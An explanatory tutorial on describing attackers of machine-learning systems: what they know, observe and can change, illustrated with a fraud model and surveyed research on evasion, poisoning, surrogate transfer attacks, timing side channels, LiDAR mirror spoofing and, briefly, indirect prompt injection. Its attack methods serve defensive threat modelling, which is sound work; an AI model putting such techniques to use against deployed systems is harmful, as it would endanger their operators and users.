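# Describing an attacker on a machine-learning system: what it knows, what it sees and what it can change

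## What an adversary model is and what its three parts say

An adversary model is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, what it knows about a system, and what it can see and change. Much of the machine-learning literature calls this a "threat model". Security engineers write one before they claim that a system is safe or at risk, because the claim has little meaning without it. A spam filter that holds up well against a stranger sending mail from outside may fail badly against an employee who can edit the messages it learns from. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, starts from the principle that security is always relative to the attacker goals and capabilities that a system's designers set out to resist.

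Attackers are harder to describe for machine-learning systems than for most software. Entering input into an ordinary program usually produces a result without changing the program. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, so anyone who supplies some of that data may influence how the system behaves.

### Training, deployment and retraining

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Papernot and colleagues write it as h_θ(x), where x is the input, usually a list of values called features, and θ stands for the parameters (in a neural network, mostly its weights). In training, an algorithm uses examples to adjust θ. If the examples are labeled with the right answers, the algorithm looks for values of θ that bring the model's outputs closer to those labels. In deployment, θ stays fixed and the model computes outputs for new inputs. Retraining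 repeats the training on newer data and replaces the old θ with the new one. Some systems instead use online learning, which updates the model continually from data that arrives while it is in use.

All of this assumes that the data in deployment will resemble the training data. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary who breaks that assumption by tampering with either the training data or the inputs the model receives after training.

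Four attacks come up often. Evasion changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Poisoning changes a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Model extraction builds a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data.

Textbook accounts put poisoning in the training stage and evasion, extraction and membership inference in the deployment stage. Retraining blurs this division because an input submitted to a deployed model may later become a training example, so a single submission can affect both stages. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, gives this case as its example of influence over training, describing a system that its operators periodically retrain on data from live use, some of which an attacker can modify.

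### An illustrative payment-fraud model

For example, an imaginary payment company uses a model that reads 20 input fields for each payment and approves or declines it. A customer can set 6 of the fields directly, such as the amount and the delivery address, and can shift 3 more, such as the average size of recent payments, through their behaviour over time. The customer can't change the other 11. Customers see only "approve" or "decline", with no score or reason.

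The model handles 1,000,000 payments a week. Every week the company retrains it on outcomes, labeling disputed payments as fraud and the rest as legitimate. The attacker runs 100 accounts that each make 20 payments a week, for a total of 2,000 payments, or 0.2% of the weekly traffic. The attacker's share of the training data will be close to 0.2% but probably not equal to it, because a declined payment never goes through and so can't be disputed.

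*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) simulates a similar attacker, who poses as an ordinary user, learns only whether the system accepted or rejected each submission, and knows the number, type and range of the features. That attacker has no control over the training data. The fraud attacker has some, but only because the company retrains its model every week.

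### Knowledge, observation and influence

The attacker's knowledge of the model can include its learning algorithm, features, training data and parameters. An attacker with black-box knowledge knows only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or training data. A white-box attacker knows the internals, and many real attackers fall somewhere between the two. The fraud attacker starts with black-box knowledge.

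An observable data flow is any movement of data into, through or out of the system that the attacker can see, including side effects such as response time. The fraud attacker sees the decisions on its own 2,000 payments, but not other customers' payments or the disputes they file. The modeller also has to check whether the company's response time reveals anything, which is easy to forget because people at the company don't think of a delay as an output.

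The domain of influence is the set of data the attacker can create, change or delete, with limits on how far and how often. The fraud attacker can change 9 of the 20 fields, 3 of them only slowly, on 2,000 payments a week. These payments also enter the training data at the next retraining. Because the attacker holds the accounts, it can partly influence which of its payments end in a dispute, and therefore some of the labels.

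An attacker profile specifies these three parts for one kind of attacker on one system. A dishonest analyst inside the payment company and a merchant would each need a separate profile.

Calling an attacker "black-box" doesn't specify what it can change, as two examples of attacks on networks show. *State Frequency Estimation for Anomaly Detection* (2024) assumes an intruder who knows that a network has a detector for unusual activity but not how the detector works. The intruder listens to traffic, collects examples of normal behaviour and imitates them, but cannot delete or alter anything that others have sent. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attacker who connects a laptop to a car's internal network, the CAN bus, where messages carry no authentication. This attacker also has no knowledge of the design and can read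 all the traffic on the bus. Unlike the first attacker, it can overwrite the frames it selects, putting false values into messages that the car's components rely on, although the paper limits it to one signal in one message.

An adversary model should also state separately what the attacker can see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes experiments on a detector that looked for denial-of-service attacks in the traffic of a backbone network. The attacker injected extra traffic, called chaff, while the detector was learning what normal traffic looked like. In every version the attacker could only add traffic, but its view of the network varied. An uninformed attacker added chaff at random, a locally informed one could see the volume on the link where it entered the network, and a globally informed one could see every link and the future traffic. Nobody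 could have that last view in practice; Huang and colleagues included it to find the limit of the method. The locally informed attacker raised average traffic on the links by 10%, which increased the share of attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. It did this by watching the volume on one link, without access to the detector's internals.

The parts affect one another over time. An attacker uses its influence to submit a payment and then observes the decision, and a few thousand such pairs add up to knowledge. Papernot and colleagues note that input-output pairs reveal a good deal about a model. To avoid counting the same fact twice, it seems best to record under knowledge only what the attacker has at the outset, and to use the other two parts to judge how fast it can learn more.

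### Why the goal stands beside the profile

A profile does not include the attacker's goal, and the same profile can support very different attacks. The usual classification divides goals into three kinds. An integrity violation makes the system give the wrong answer in the attacker's favour, for instance by approving a payment on a stolen card. An availability violation makes the system useless to honest people. For example, if the model declines enough good payments, the company may have to switch it off. A privacy violation extracts something confidential, such as a working copy of the model or the fact that a certain person's payments were in the training data. The attacker with 100 accounts could pursue any of these goals, but it would use its 2,000 payments quite differently for each.

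In experiments on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores messages by the words in them, Huang and colleagues gave the attacker only the power to send email that the filter would later train on as spam. An attacker who wants the victim to give up on the filter can send messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail, so the victim turns it off. A business that wants a competitor to miss a customer's order needs only to send messages containing the words it expects in that order. Both attacks use the same power, but the dictionary attack requires little knowledge beyond the victim's language, while the focused attack depends on guessing the contents of a particular message.

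The attacker's goal can also shrink its domain of influence. In the backbone study, Huang and colleagues ruled out an attacker who falsifies the traffic reports that reach the detector, reasoning that the attacker wants to stay hidden until its main attack is over. Similarly, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, notes that an attacker who modifies malicious code to get past a detector has to keep the code working. The fraud attacker could set a payment to one cent, but it won't if its goal is to steal money.

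So the complete adversary model for the fraud example is a goal plus a profile. "An attacker with 100 accounts and black-box knowledge" is only the profile, and without the goal the company can't tell whether to worry about that attacker.

### Earlier taxonomies

Most of these ideas had names by 2011. Huang and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, in a taxonomy that extends earlier work by some of the same researchers. Influence is causative if the attacker affects the training data and exploratory if it does not. Security violation describes whether the attack harms integrity, availability or privacy. Specificity runs from targeted, where the attacker cares about a few particular inputs, to indiscriminate, where any error of the right kind will do. They describe an attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker chooses one procedure for corrupting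 the training data and another for corrupting the data the trained model is used on. An exploratory attack uses only the second procedure.

The influence axis alone is coarse because it puts an attacker who controls 0.2% of the training data in the same category as one who controls half. Huang and colleagues apparently recognized this, since they also discuss which features an attacker can alter and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the algorithm, the features and the data. Those discussions are closer to a profile than the three axes are. They also include the local and global views of network traffic, which are classified as knowledge.

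Papernot and colleagues extended the analysis from the learning algorithm to the data pipeline around it. A system collects inputs from sensors or stored records, processes them, runs the model and passes the output to something that acts on it. An adversary may interfere at any of these stages. Because each stage passes data to the next and somebody may be watching, the pipeline is the natural starting point for a list of observable flows. Their table of attacks on deployed models has separate columns for knowledge of the model, access to its input and output, and access to its training data. These columns nearly match the three-part model, except that "access" can mean reading or writing. They do separate the two when discussing training data. An adversary who can read the data can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target on which to prepare attacks, while an adversary who can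 write to it can corrupt the target itself.

Biggio and Roli describe the attacker by its goal, knowledge and capability, and derive a strategy from them. They write knowledge as a list, θ = (D, X, f, w), of the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. (This θ is not the θ of h_θ above.) A hat over a letter marks something the attacker has had to estimate. Capability consists of influence, which is causative or exploratory, and Φ(D_c), the set of modifications that the attacker can make to its starting samples D_c. The strategy is then an optimisation problem, which is to find the modification in Φ(D_c) that best serves the goal, given θ. This formulation is useful because an engineer can compute and test it. The scheme has no separate category for observation, and treats feedback from the classifier as a way of acquiring knowledge.

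The current official taxonomy is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by type of AI system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. For predictive models, which classify or estimate, it lists six capabilities: control of training data, test data, the model and source code, a limit on control over labels, and query access. For generative models it adds resource control, the power to alter documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. Attackers use this for indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a language model will later read on someone else's behalf. The taxonomy also adds a goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's output.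 The guidance is voluntary. NIST's publication page still lists the 2025 edition as final, with a June 2025 note that an error on one page will be corrected in a later revision.

Query access is the awkward item here because it covers both submitting an input and receiving the prediction, and an attacker may well have only one of these abilities. For example, someone who can slip a document into a company's files may never see the output that the company's model produces from it. The NIST glossary mentions side channels such as execution time, but the list of capabilities does not include them.

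| Work | Knowledge of the model | Observable data flows | Domain of influence | Main addition and main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Algorithm, features and data, outside the three axes | Local or global view, under knowledge | Causative or exploratory, with limits on each feature | Adds specificity; no heading for observation |
| Papernot and colleagues | White-box or black-box | Access to input and output | Injecting or modifying data, or corrupting the learning algorithm | Adds the whole pipeline; "access" mixes reading and writing |
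| Biggio and Roli | D, X, f and w, each known or estimated | Feedback, under knowledge | Influence plus permitted modifications | Adds a computable strategy; no heading for observation |
| Vassilev and colleagues | White-, grey- or black-box | Half of query access | Control of data, model, code or outside resources | Adds generative AI and misuse; sending and seeing share one capability |

The labels "knowledge of the model", "observable data flows" and "domain of influence" are not a standard set. None of these four taxonomies uses them together, and the combination can't be credited to anyone in particular. Applied work mostly uses the older vocabulary. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) combines the influence axis with white-, grey- and black-box knowledge, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) also sorts attacks into those three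 knowledge categories. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) is more careful than most because it lists an attacker's access separately from its knowledge, and allows for an attacker who can access the raw data but not the training set that the developers make from it.

The closest match to these three parts comes from outside machine learning. The CAN bus paper describes its attacker with a scheme from Teixeira and colleagues, who divide an adversary's resources into model knowledge, disclosure resources and disruption resources. These correspond almost exactly to what an attacker knows, sees and can change, except that the "model" here is the vehicle's confidential design data rather than a trained classifier. In the car, the attacker has no model knowledge, its disclosure resource is the traffic already on the bus, and its disruption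 resource is the one signal it overwrites.

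## Step one: state what the attacker knows

Many papers describe what the attacker knows only as "black-box", a term that can mean quite different attackers. In *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a black-box attacker can query the target model but has no other access to it. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the black-box attacker does not query the target while preparing an attack, and works instead on other models whose parameters it can read. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) also rules out queries, but its attacker has a labeled training set and knows which features the target extracts from network traffic.

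The attacker in the first paper can query the model but may have no data. The attacker in the last paper has data but can't query the model, so a limit on queries would hamper only the first. Research on privacy attacks uses the term "black-box" even more loosely. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) points out that "black-box" experiments in that field usually give the attacker full confidence scores and complete knowledge of the model's architecture and training process.

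### Four things to know about a model

The list (D, X, f, w) of training data, features, algorithm and parameters is a better starting point. Biggio and Roli use it, with hats for estimates, to separate four cases:

- Perfect knowledge is (D, X, f, w), the white-box attacker.
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data is (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and collects its own data from a similar source.
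- Limited knowledge with surrogate learners is (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), where the attacker has to guess the algorithm too.
- "Zero knowledge" is (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

An attacker that doesn't know the real parameters gets ŵ by training a model using D̂, X̂ and f̂, so errors in any of these carry over into ŵ. Even if all three are exact, ŵ won't exactly match w, because training involves random choices. For example, *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) assumes an attacker that knows all the training settings except the random seed, which outsiders often lack even for a published model.

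Biggio and Roli are sceptical of the "zero knowledge" label because any user knows what task the model performs, and therefore roughly what data it learned from. For example, a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes can affect the model's decision. If a malware detector monitors what a program does when it runs, inserting code that never runs will have no effect. For images, the features are the pixels, so they are hardly secret.

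### Which attacker knows more?

The four-part list doesn't rank attackers. For example, it doesn't establish whether an attacker who knows a model's exact architecture but sees only its final answers ranks above one who sees full scores but has only narrowed the architecture down to a few candidates. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) presents a framework for comparing such attackers on image classifiers. It represents each kind of information as an oracle, a device that returns that information when the attacker queries it. One oracle dominates another if an attacker can efficiently work out the second oracle's output from the first's. If an attacker has two oracles and neither dominates the other, the framework combines them into one that returns both outputs.

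A Hasse diagram shows such an ordering. More informative items go higher, and a line joins two items when the upper one dominates the lower one and no other item comes between them in the ordering.

The ordering for information about the model itself is small enough to work out by hand. It has five basic items: the parameters, the scores (a number for each class), the labels (the winning class only), the exact architecture, and a shortlist of possible architectures.

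Scores dominate labels, because the attacker can pick the class with the highest score. Labels don't dominate scores. Two models might give the same label for every input but different scores for one of them, and somebody who sees only labels could never tell them apart. The exact architecture dominates the shortlist, since an attacker who knows the architecture knows an entry on the list, while going the other way would take a lucky guess. Parameters dominate everything else, because the attacker can run the model to get the scores and read off the architecture. The reverse fails for non-linear models, where infinitely many parameter settings may fit any finite set of answers. (With a linear model, enough scores let the attacker solve for the parameters.)

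Combining the items gives this diagram:

```
                    parameters
                        |
              scores + architecture
               /                \
   scores + shortlist      labels + architecture
        /         \          /         \
    scores    labels + shortlist    architecture
        \         /          \         /
          labels               shortlist
```

The two attackers in the example are at "labels + architecture" and "scores + shortlist". No upward path joins these points, so neither attacker knows more than the other. The diagram also shows which test results carry over from one point to another. An attacker can always ignore information, so an attack that works at one point also works at every point above it, and a defence that stops every possible attack at one point also stops every attack at the points below it. Results don't carry over between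 points that no upward path joins.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw similar diagrams for three other categories. For data, the attacker may have the target's own training set, other samples from the same distribution, unrelated data, or a mixture of these. For training, knowing the full procedure dominates knowing a single fact about it, such as the loss function. For defences, knowing the method and its settings dominates knowing only the method, which dominates having a list of candidate methods.

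Fenaux and Kerschbaum then gathered 83 papers on attacks, narrowed them to 20, and compared published success rates, meaning the share of inputs that the target gets wrong. Against undefended models on ImageNet (a standard set of photographs), an attack that used only labels reached 99.49%, and one that sent no queries but had the training data, the training procedure and a shortlist of architectures reached 93.48%. The models in the second test already got about 25% of images wrong without an attack, so they also compute a score by subtracting the square of that error rate from the square of the success rate, which gives 0.9348² − 0.2514² ≈ 0.81.

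On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an attack with only unrelated data reached 47.19%, against 92.62% for one that had the training data. Differences in knowledge probably don't explain the whole gap, because the weaker result comes from a single custom model and the papers in the survey differ in how much they let the attacker change an image. There is firmer evidence that most of the attacks that avoid querying the target rely on its training procedure, an assumption the papers make without listing it.

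### How a surrogate turns partial knowledge into an attack

An attacker wants the training procedure so that it can build a surrogate model. It collects data D̂, labels the data from public records or from the target's own decisions, and trains the surrogate on D̂. The attacker can read all of the surrogate's parameters, so it can run a white-box attack on the surrogate and then send the result to the target.

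A common choice is projected gradient descent, which changes an input x in small steps:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign( ∇_x L(ŵ, x_t, y) ) )

L is the loss, which measures how far the surrogate's output is from the correct label y. The gradient ∇_x L shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss, α sets the step size, and Π brings the input back within the changes the attacker is allowed to make. An attacker with a surrogate uses ŵ where a white-box attacker would use w, and relies on transfer, meaning that an input that fools the surrogate also fools the target.

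How well this works depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and some published surrogates are very close. Fenaux and Kerschbaum examined the original tests of this attack, including a "black-box" attack from an independently trained copy of the target. In their tables, that attacker has the target's architecture, scores, training data and original training procedure, is fully aware of its defence, and lacks almost nothing except w.

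*Contract And Conquer* notes that transfer is not guaranteed to succeed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined a common test protocol that lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range and counts any wrong answer as a success. Under these rules, the choice of surrogate alone could produce a high success rate, so the protocol can overestimate how well an attack transfers.

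*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports a larger and more uniform comparison, with nine attacks on 181 image models. The researchers varied whether the surrogate had a defence against such attacks. The best attack raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 percentage points with undefended surrogates and by 17.19 points with defended ones. The pattern reversed against undefended targets, where the attack behind the 17.19 figure added 79.57 points with an undefended surrogate but at most 26.80 with a defended one. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they were.

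### Withholding one kind of knowledge at a time

An experimenter can find out which knowledge matters most by starting with a white-box attacker and restricting it. *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents the FAIL model for this purpose. The letters stand for features (which ones the attacker can read), algorithm (which one it uses to prepare the attack), instances (which labeled training examples it has) and leverage (which features it can modify). In the three-part model, the first three belong under knowledge and leverage under domain of influence.

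For each dimension, they wrote questions that a modeller can ask about a real system. Could the company keep some features secret, and could an attacker still get their exact values? Is the class of algorithm public? Does the attacker have enough examples to train a good classifier? They also checked whether each earlier paper stated a limit on the attacker along each dimension and whether it tested that limit. Some papers did neither. A "black-box" attacker knew the full feature representation in one paper and only the raw data in another.

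Their first test used an existing evasion attack on a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. In each experiment, they ran 100 attacks and recorded how often the attack fooled the attacker's surrogate and how often it fooled the target.

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| The outer 3 pixels of each image, 32% of the features | 67% | 3% |
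| The outer 6 pixels, 62% of the features | 86% | 7% |
| The architecture; its surrogate had one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| The architecture; its surrogate had half the neurons in some layers | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training images | 93% | 18% |

The attacker badly misjudges its own success in every row but the first. An attacker with only a surrogate would expect the attack to succeed most of the time and then see it fail. An attacker who can watch the target's decisions would notice the problem and could start to correct it.

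An earlier study of the same attack reported over 80% success with limited knowledge of the algorithm and the training data. Suciu and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier study generated its attacker's training data in a way that made the surrogate a closer copy of the target than it appeared.

Their second test used their own poisoning attack on an Android malware detector, a linear classifier with 545,333 features. The attacker wants the detector to pass one particular malicious app. The attacker adds a few of that app's features to harmless apps and gets the altered apps into the training set, where they keep their "harmless" label. The white-box attacker succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attempts. An attacker who used a different training algorithm or the wrong settings succeeded 33% to 35% of the time. An attacker who knew only 20% or 60% of the features succeeded at most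 12% of the time.

Suciu and colleagues conclude that secret features are the most promising protection they tested, at least for the linear classifier. They limit the claim because secrecy did little to stop the same poisoning method on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. The white-box attacker succeeded 70% of the time, attackers missing 39% of the features succeeded 63% of the time, and those missing 66% succeeded 71% of the time.

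The digit results are also old, and they come from one attack on one small network. In the 2025 comparison by Fenaux and colleagues, several attacks raised the error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 models by about 90 percentage points, though the attacker had never accessed those models. Keeping the architecture secret gave them little protection. But the attackers knew every pixel the targets used and trained surrogates on the same public data, so the experiment doesn't test whether secret features protect a model. A payment model may be more like the malware detector, because its owner can keep some input fields private.

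### Withholding knowledge from a privacy attack

Evasion and poisoning target a model's answers. Suri and colleagues studied distribution inference, in which the attacker wants to learn a statistic about the whole training set, such as the proportion of women in it.

Their attack is another use of surrogates. The attacker trains one group of models on data with 50% women and another on data with, say, 20%. It gives the same inputs to the target and to all the surrogates and compares the scores. For a surrogate N and the target M, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over inputs x of

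Σ_c N(x)_c · log( N(x)_c / M(x)_c ),

where c runs over the classes. The gap is zero when the two models give identical scores. The attacker then pairs surrogates from the two groups, and each pair votes for the group whose member is closer to the target. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

On US census data, Suri and colleagues tried every combination of four model types for the target and the attacker. The attack was right 86.9% of the time on average when the two models had a similar capacity to learn complicated patterns, and 72.7% of the time when they did not. The attacker did worst when using linear surrogate models against a three-layer network, where accuracy was 56.3%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

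Suri and colleagues also withheld the feature extractor, a ready-made network that turns an image into features before the main model sees it. On X-rays of children's hands, used to estimate bone age, the attack's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 91.2% when the attacker and the target no longer shared an extractor. On photographs of celebrities, an attacker who trained the target's architecture from scratch reached 85.3%, while one who used a ready-made extractor to save effort, when the target did not use that extractor, reached 71.0%. They convert such accuracies into the number of training records an attacker would have to see to guess equally well, and by that measure the drop was from 3.2 records to 0.5.

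Changing what the attacker observes, from scores to labels alone, lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 77.8% on the photographs and from 82.5% to 77.3% on the census data. On the photographs, then, an attacker without the right extractor did worse than one without scores, and a company that only hid its scores would have left most of the risk in place.

Their attack also beat the best known white-box attack in most settings, although the white-box attacker had strictly more information. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding useful patterns in a huge set of raw parameters. Biggio and Roli recommend white-box tests because such tests give an upper bound on the damage, but a test that uses a weak white-box attack may understate what an outsider can do.

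### Should the defender assume that secrets leak?

Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system being used". Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can make attacks harder, since attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. But they object to relying on secrecy, because someone can still find a hidden flaw, and secrecy keeps out the people who might have reported it.

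Some secrets are also easy to guess. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* observes that developers who adapt an existing model mostly follow a few published methods, so an attacker may need only a few tries to find the undisclosed details. The attacker in that paper already has the finished model, an advantage most outsiders lack.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to its own defence. The attackers infer information from a shared chip's power use, and the defence distorts the data they rely on according to a fixed, public rule. An attacker who knows the rule can apply the same distortion to its own training data and retrain. A test that used only an attacker trained on undistorted data would miss this. The researchers tested the retrained attacker, and they call their method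 obfuscation and do not claim that it is secure against that attacker. They suggest that a fresh, secret, random distortion for each use would probably protect better.

One reason to assume a more realistic attacker is to avoid wasted effort. Suciu and colleagues argue that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat, since most security-critical systems use proprietary models and a white-box attacker may not resemble their real attackers. Fenaux and colleagues likewise call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems. A company that prepares only for a white-box attacker could spend its budget on the wrong problem. It could also miss a cheap measure like keeping some features private, because a test that gives the attacker full knowledge can't show whether secrecy helps.

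Fenaux and colleagues also tried to measure how much an attacker gains from being told whether a model has a defence. They used their measured error rates as payoffs in two games. In one, the attacker and defender choose at the same time, and in the other, the attacker sees the defender's choice before choosing. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points. They take this as a sign that transparency can conflict with security. It can, but the effect here is small, and one of their examples shows why. With one attack on CIFAR-10, the defended model had the lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker chose. With an undefended surrogate, the error rate was 15.68% for the defended model and 85.55% for the undefended one. With a defended surrogate, the rates were 29.47% and 29.82%. Any sensible defender would therefore use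 the defence, and the attacker could work that out without being told.

A secret's value seems to depend on how hard it is to learn and how quickly the owner can replace it. Kerckhoffs allowed ciphers to depend on a secret key because the users could change the key. A random distortion chosen afresh for each use is also easy to replace, but replacing a list of input features means redesigning the model. It therefore makes sense to test every defence against an attacker who knows how it works, and to consider an attacker with realistic knowledge when deciding which threats to spend money on first. For most systems, this means writing two knowledge entries, one for each attacker.

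### The knowledge entry for the fraud attacker

The attacker with 100 accounts starts at (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). It knows that the model detects fraud and must have been trained on past payments. It fills in 6 of the 20 input fields itself, so it can reasonably guess that the model uses them. It may also suspect that the company tracks behaviour such as average spending, which would explain the 3 fields that the attacker can change slowly. It has no direct way to learn what the other 11 fields are.

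The second column below describes the same attacker after someone leaks the company's design document.

| Component | Outsider with 100 accounts | Same attacker with the design document |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, D | Own past payments and any public fraud data | The same |
| Features, X | 6 fields it fills in; a guess at 3 more; 11 unknown | All 20 fields |
| Algorithm, f | A shortlist, such as decision trees, logistic regression or a neural network | Known |
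| Parameters, w | None until it trains a surrogate | None until it trains a better surrogate |
| Defences | Unknown | Whatever the document describes |

The outsider's knowledge of the model starts at "shortlist" in the Hasse diagram. The approve-or-decline decisions will move it up to "labels + shortlist", but they belong in the observation part of the profile. The outsider knows at most 9 of the 20 fields (45%), so its first surrogate may be poor. The malware attackers who knew 20% or 60% of the features did badly, but they had no decisions from the target to learn from, whereas this attacker gets up to 2,000 a week.

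The company should also note how long each item would stay useful if it leaked. Retraining replaces the parameters every week, but last week's model would still make a very good surrogate. The list of 20 fields would stay accurate until the company redesigned the model.

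## Step two: trace what the attacker can see

The second part of the profile lists the data that reaches the attacker while the system runs. This is separate from what the attacker knows, because someone who has read the design of a mobile network's algorithm may never see one of its outputs.

An engineer can fill in this entry by drawing a diagram with a box for every component, data store and person that handles data, and an arrow wherever data moves between boxes. The engineer then marks on each arrow who can read the data, how precisely they can read it given any rounding or noise, and after how long a delay. Delay matters because the system may have changed by the time the attacker learns something about it.

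In the payment company, one route runs from the customer's form to a component that adds the account's history, then to the model, then to a rule that turns the model's score into "approve" or "decline", and back to the customer. A second route takes payments and disputes into the training data, and from there into next week's model. The attacker with 100 accounts has this view of them:

| Flow | Can the attacker read it? | How precisely | How late |
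|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on its own payments | Yes | Approve or decline | At once |
| The model's scores | No | | |
| Response time | Yes | Limited by network delays | At once |
| Disputes on its own accounts | Yes | Disputed or not | When someone files the dispute |
| Other customers' payments and disputes | Only indirectly | Through changes in its own decisions | After the next retraining |

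The last row is easy to miss because no single arrow runs from another customer to the attacker. To catch such cases, the engineer can start from each piece of data worth protecting and follow the arrows forward until they reach the attacker or end.

### Response times and other side effects

Side effects such as response time, resource use and physical reactions need arrows too. According to *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025), attackers on machine-learning intrusion detectors often have little other information. Frequent test inputs can set off alerts, so an attacker may prefer to watch response times, packet delays or resource use, which the paper calls silent probing. The proposed defence makes small, changing alterations to the traffic features that the attacker seems to be exploiting.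 In the table's terms, the signal stays readable but becomes less precise.

Software can leak information through its timing even if it never outputs a prediction. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examines databases and other software that use a model internally to run faster. For example, a learned index uses a model to guess where a database stores a record. A bad guess slows the search, but the user still gets the right record. An attacker on such a system doesn't see even the model's final choice, so the usual ways of building a surrogate model don't directly apply.

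Schuster and colleagues have a three-step method for finding the risks that a learned component adds:

1. Find the learned components. List the information flows that each adds to the system, and check whether it weakens the guarantees on worst-case performance.
2. Check which attacks these changes make possible. Training data can leak only if there is a path from it to the component's output, and poisoning requires a way for the attacker to influence the training data.
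3. Put the component back into the whole system and ask who shares it. A user can send requests and time the answers, while an outsider has to find a side channel or tamper with the system's surroundings.

The first step compares the system with a version that has no learning, which keeps the list short by leaving out anything a database would reveal without the model. Schuster and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of system. Users share eight of them, and in all eight, learning made it likely that one user could find out about others by timing requests.

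They tested this on BAO, a learned query optimizer. A query optimizer chooses the sequence of operations a database uses to answer a query. BAO does this by picking one of several configurations of an existing optimizer, and it retrains at intervals on recent queries. Retraining adds a path from one user's past query, through the training data and the choice of configuration, to how long another user's query takes. Anyone who can send queries can observe this effect by timing them.

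The attacker wants to find out whether somebody recently ran a particular query. It knows the data and BAO's design but not which queries other people have run. Beforehand, it times the query under each configuration. It also trains its own copies of BAO, with and without the query in the training data, to see which configuration they tend to choose. Then it sends the query to the real database, times the answer to the nearest second, works out from the time which configuration BAO chose, and guesses whether somebody had run the query.

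Schuster and colleagues tested 167 complex target queries. For each one, they trained BAO 50 times on 100 queries that included the target and 50 times on 100 that did not. For 25% of the targets, the attacker's claims that someone had run the query were right more than 90% of the time, but on average it detected only 24% of the cases where someone had. For another 22%, its claims were right 50% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. When the researchers switched off BAO's learning in a separate check, earlier use of a query made hardly any difference to its running time, so the leak seems to come from the learning.

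The target query was present in half of the trials, which makes the attacker look more reliable than it might be in practice. If someone ran the query in only one training batch out of ten, a claim that it was present would be right about half the time, compared with 90% of the time in the experiment. The attack would still be useful to somebody who already strongly suspected that the query was present.

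### When the only signal is a car braking

An attacker usually learns less from a system's physical reactions than from its response times. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who places ordinary mirrors beside a road to deceive a self-driving car. The car's LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a 3D map of points. A mirror can send the pulses to another surface, making the sensor record an object where there is none, or deflect them so that a real object disappears from the map. The attacker has no access to the car's software or sensor data and gets feedback only from whether the car brakes or swerves.

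Yahia and colleagues tested the mirrors, which cost about $60, on a car running Autoware, a complete set of software for autonomous driving. With two mirror tiles, the software labeled the phantom object "unknown". With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. The researchers could read these outputs, but an attacker at the roadside could not.

They then let the car drive itself at 8 km/h towards the six tiles. The car stopped for the phantom at all three mirror angles they tried. At one angle it stopped well before the turn, at another partway into the turn, and at the third only when the phantom was very close. An attacker who notes where the car stops can therefore learn roughly when the phantom appeared.

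An attacker who recorded only whether the car stopped would learn much less. In simulation, three arrangements of mirrors produced about 200, 55 and 25 false points, and the car made an emergency stop with all three. An attacker who only wants the car to brake doesn't need to tell these cases apart, but one who wants to understand the detector would have to wait for more cars, some of which would brake for other reasons.

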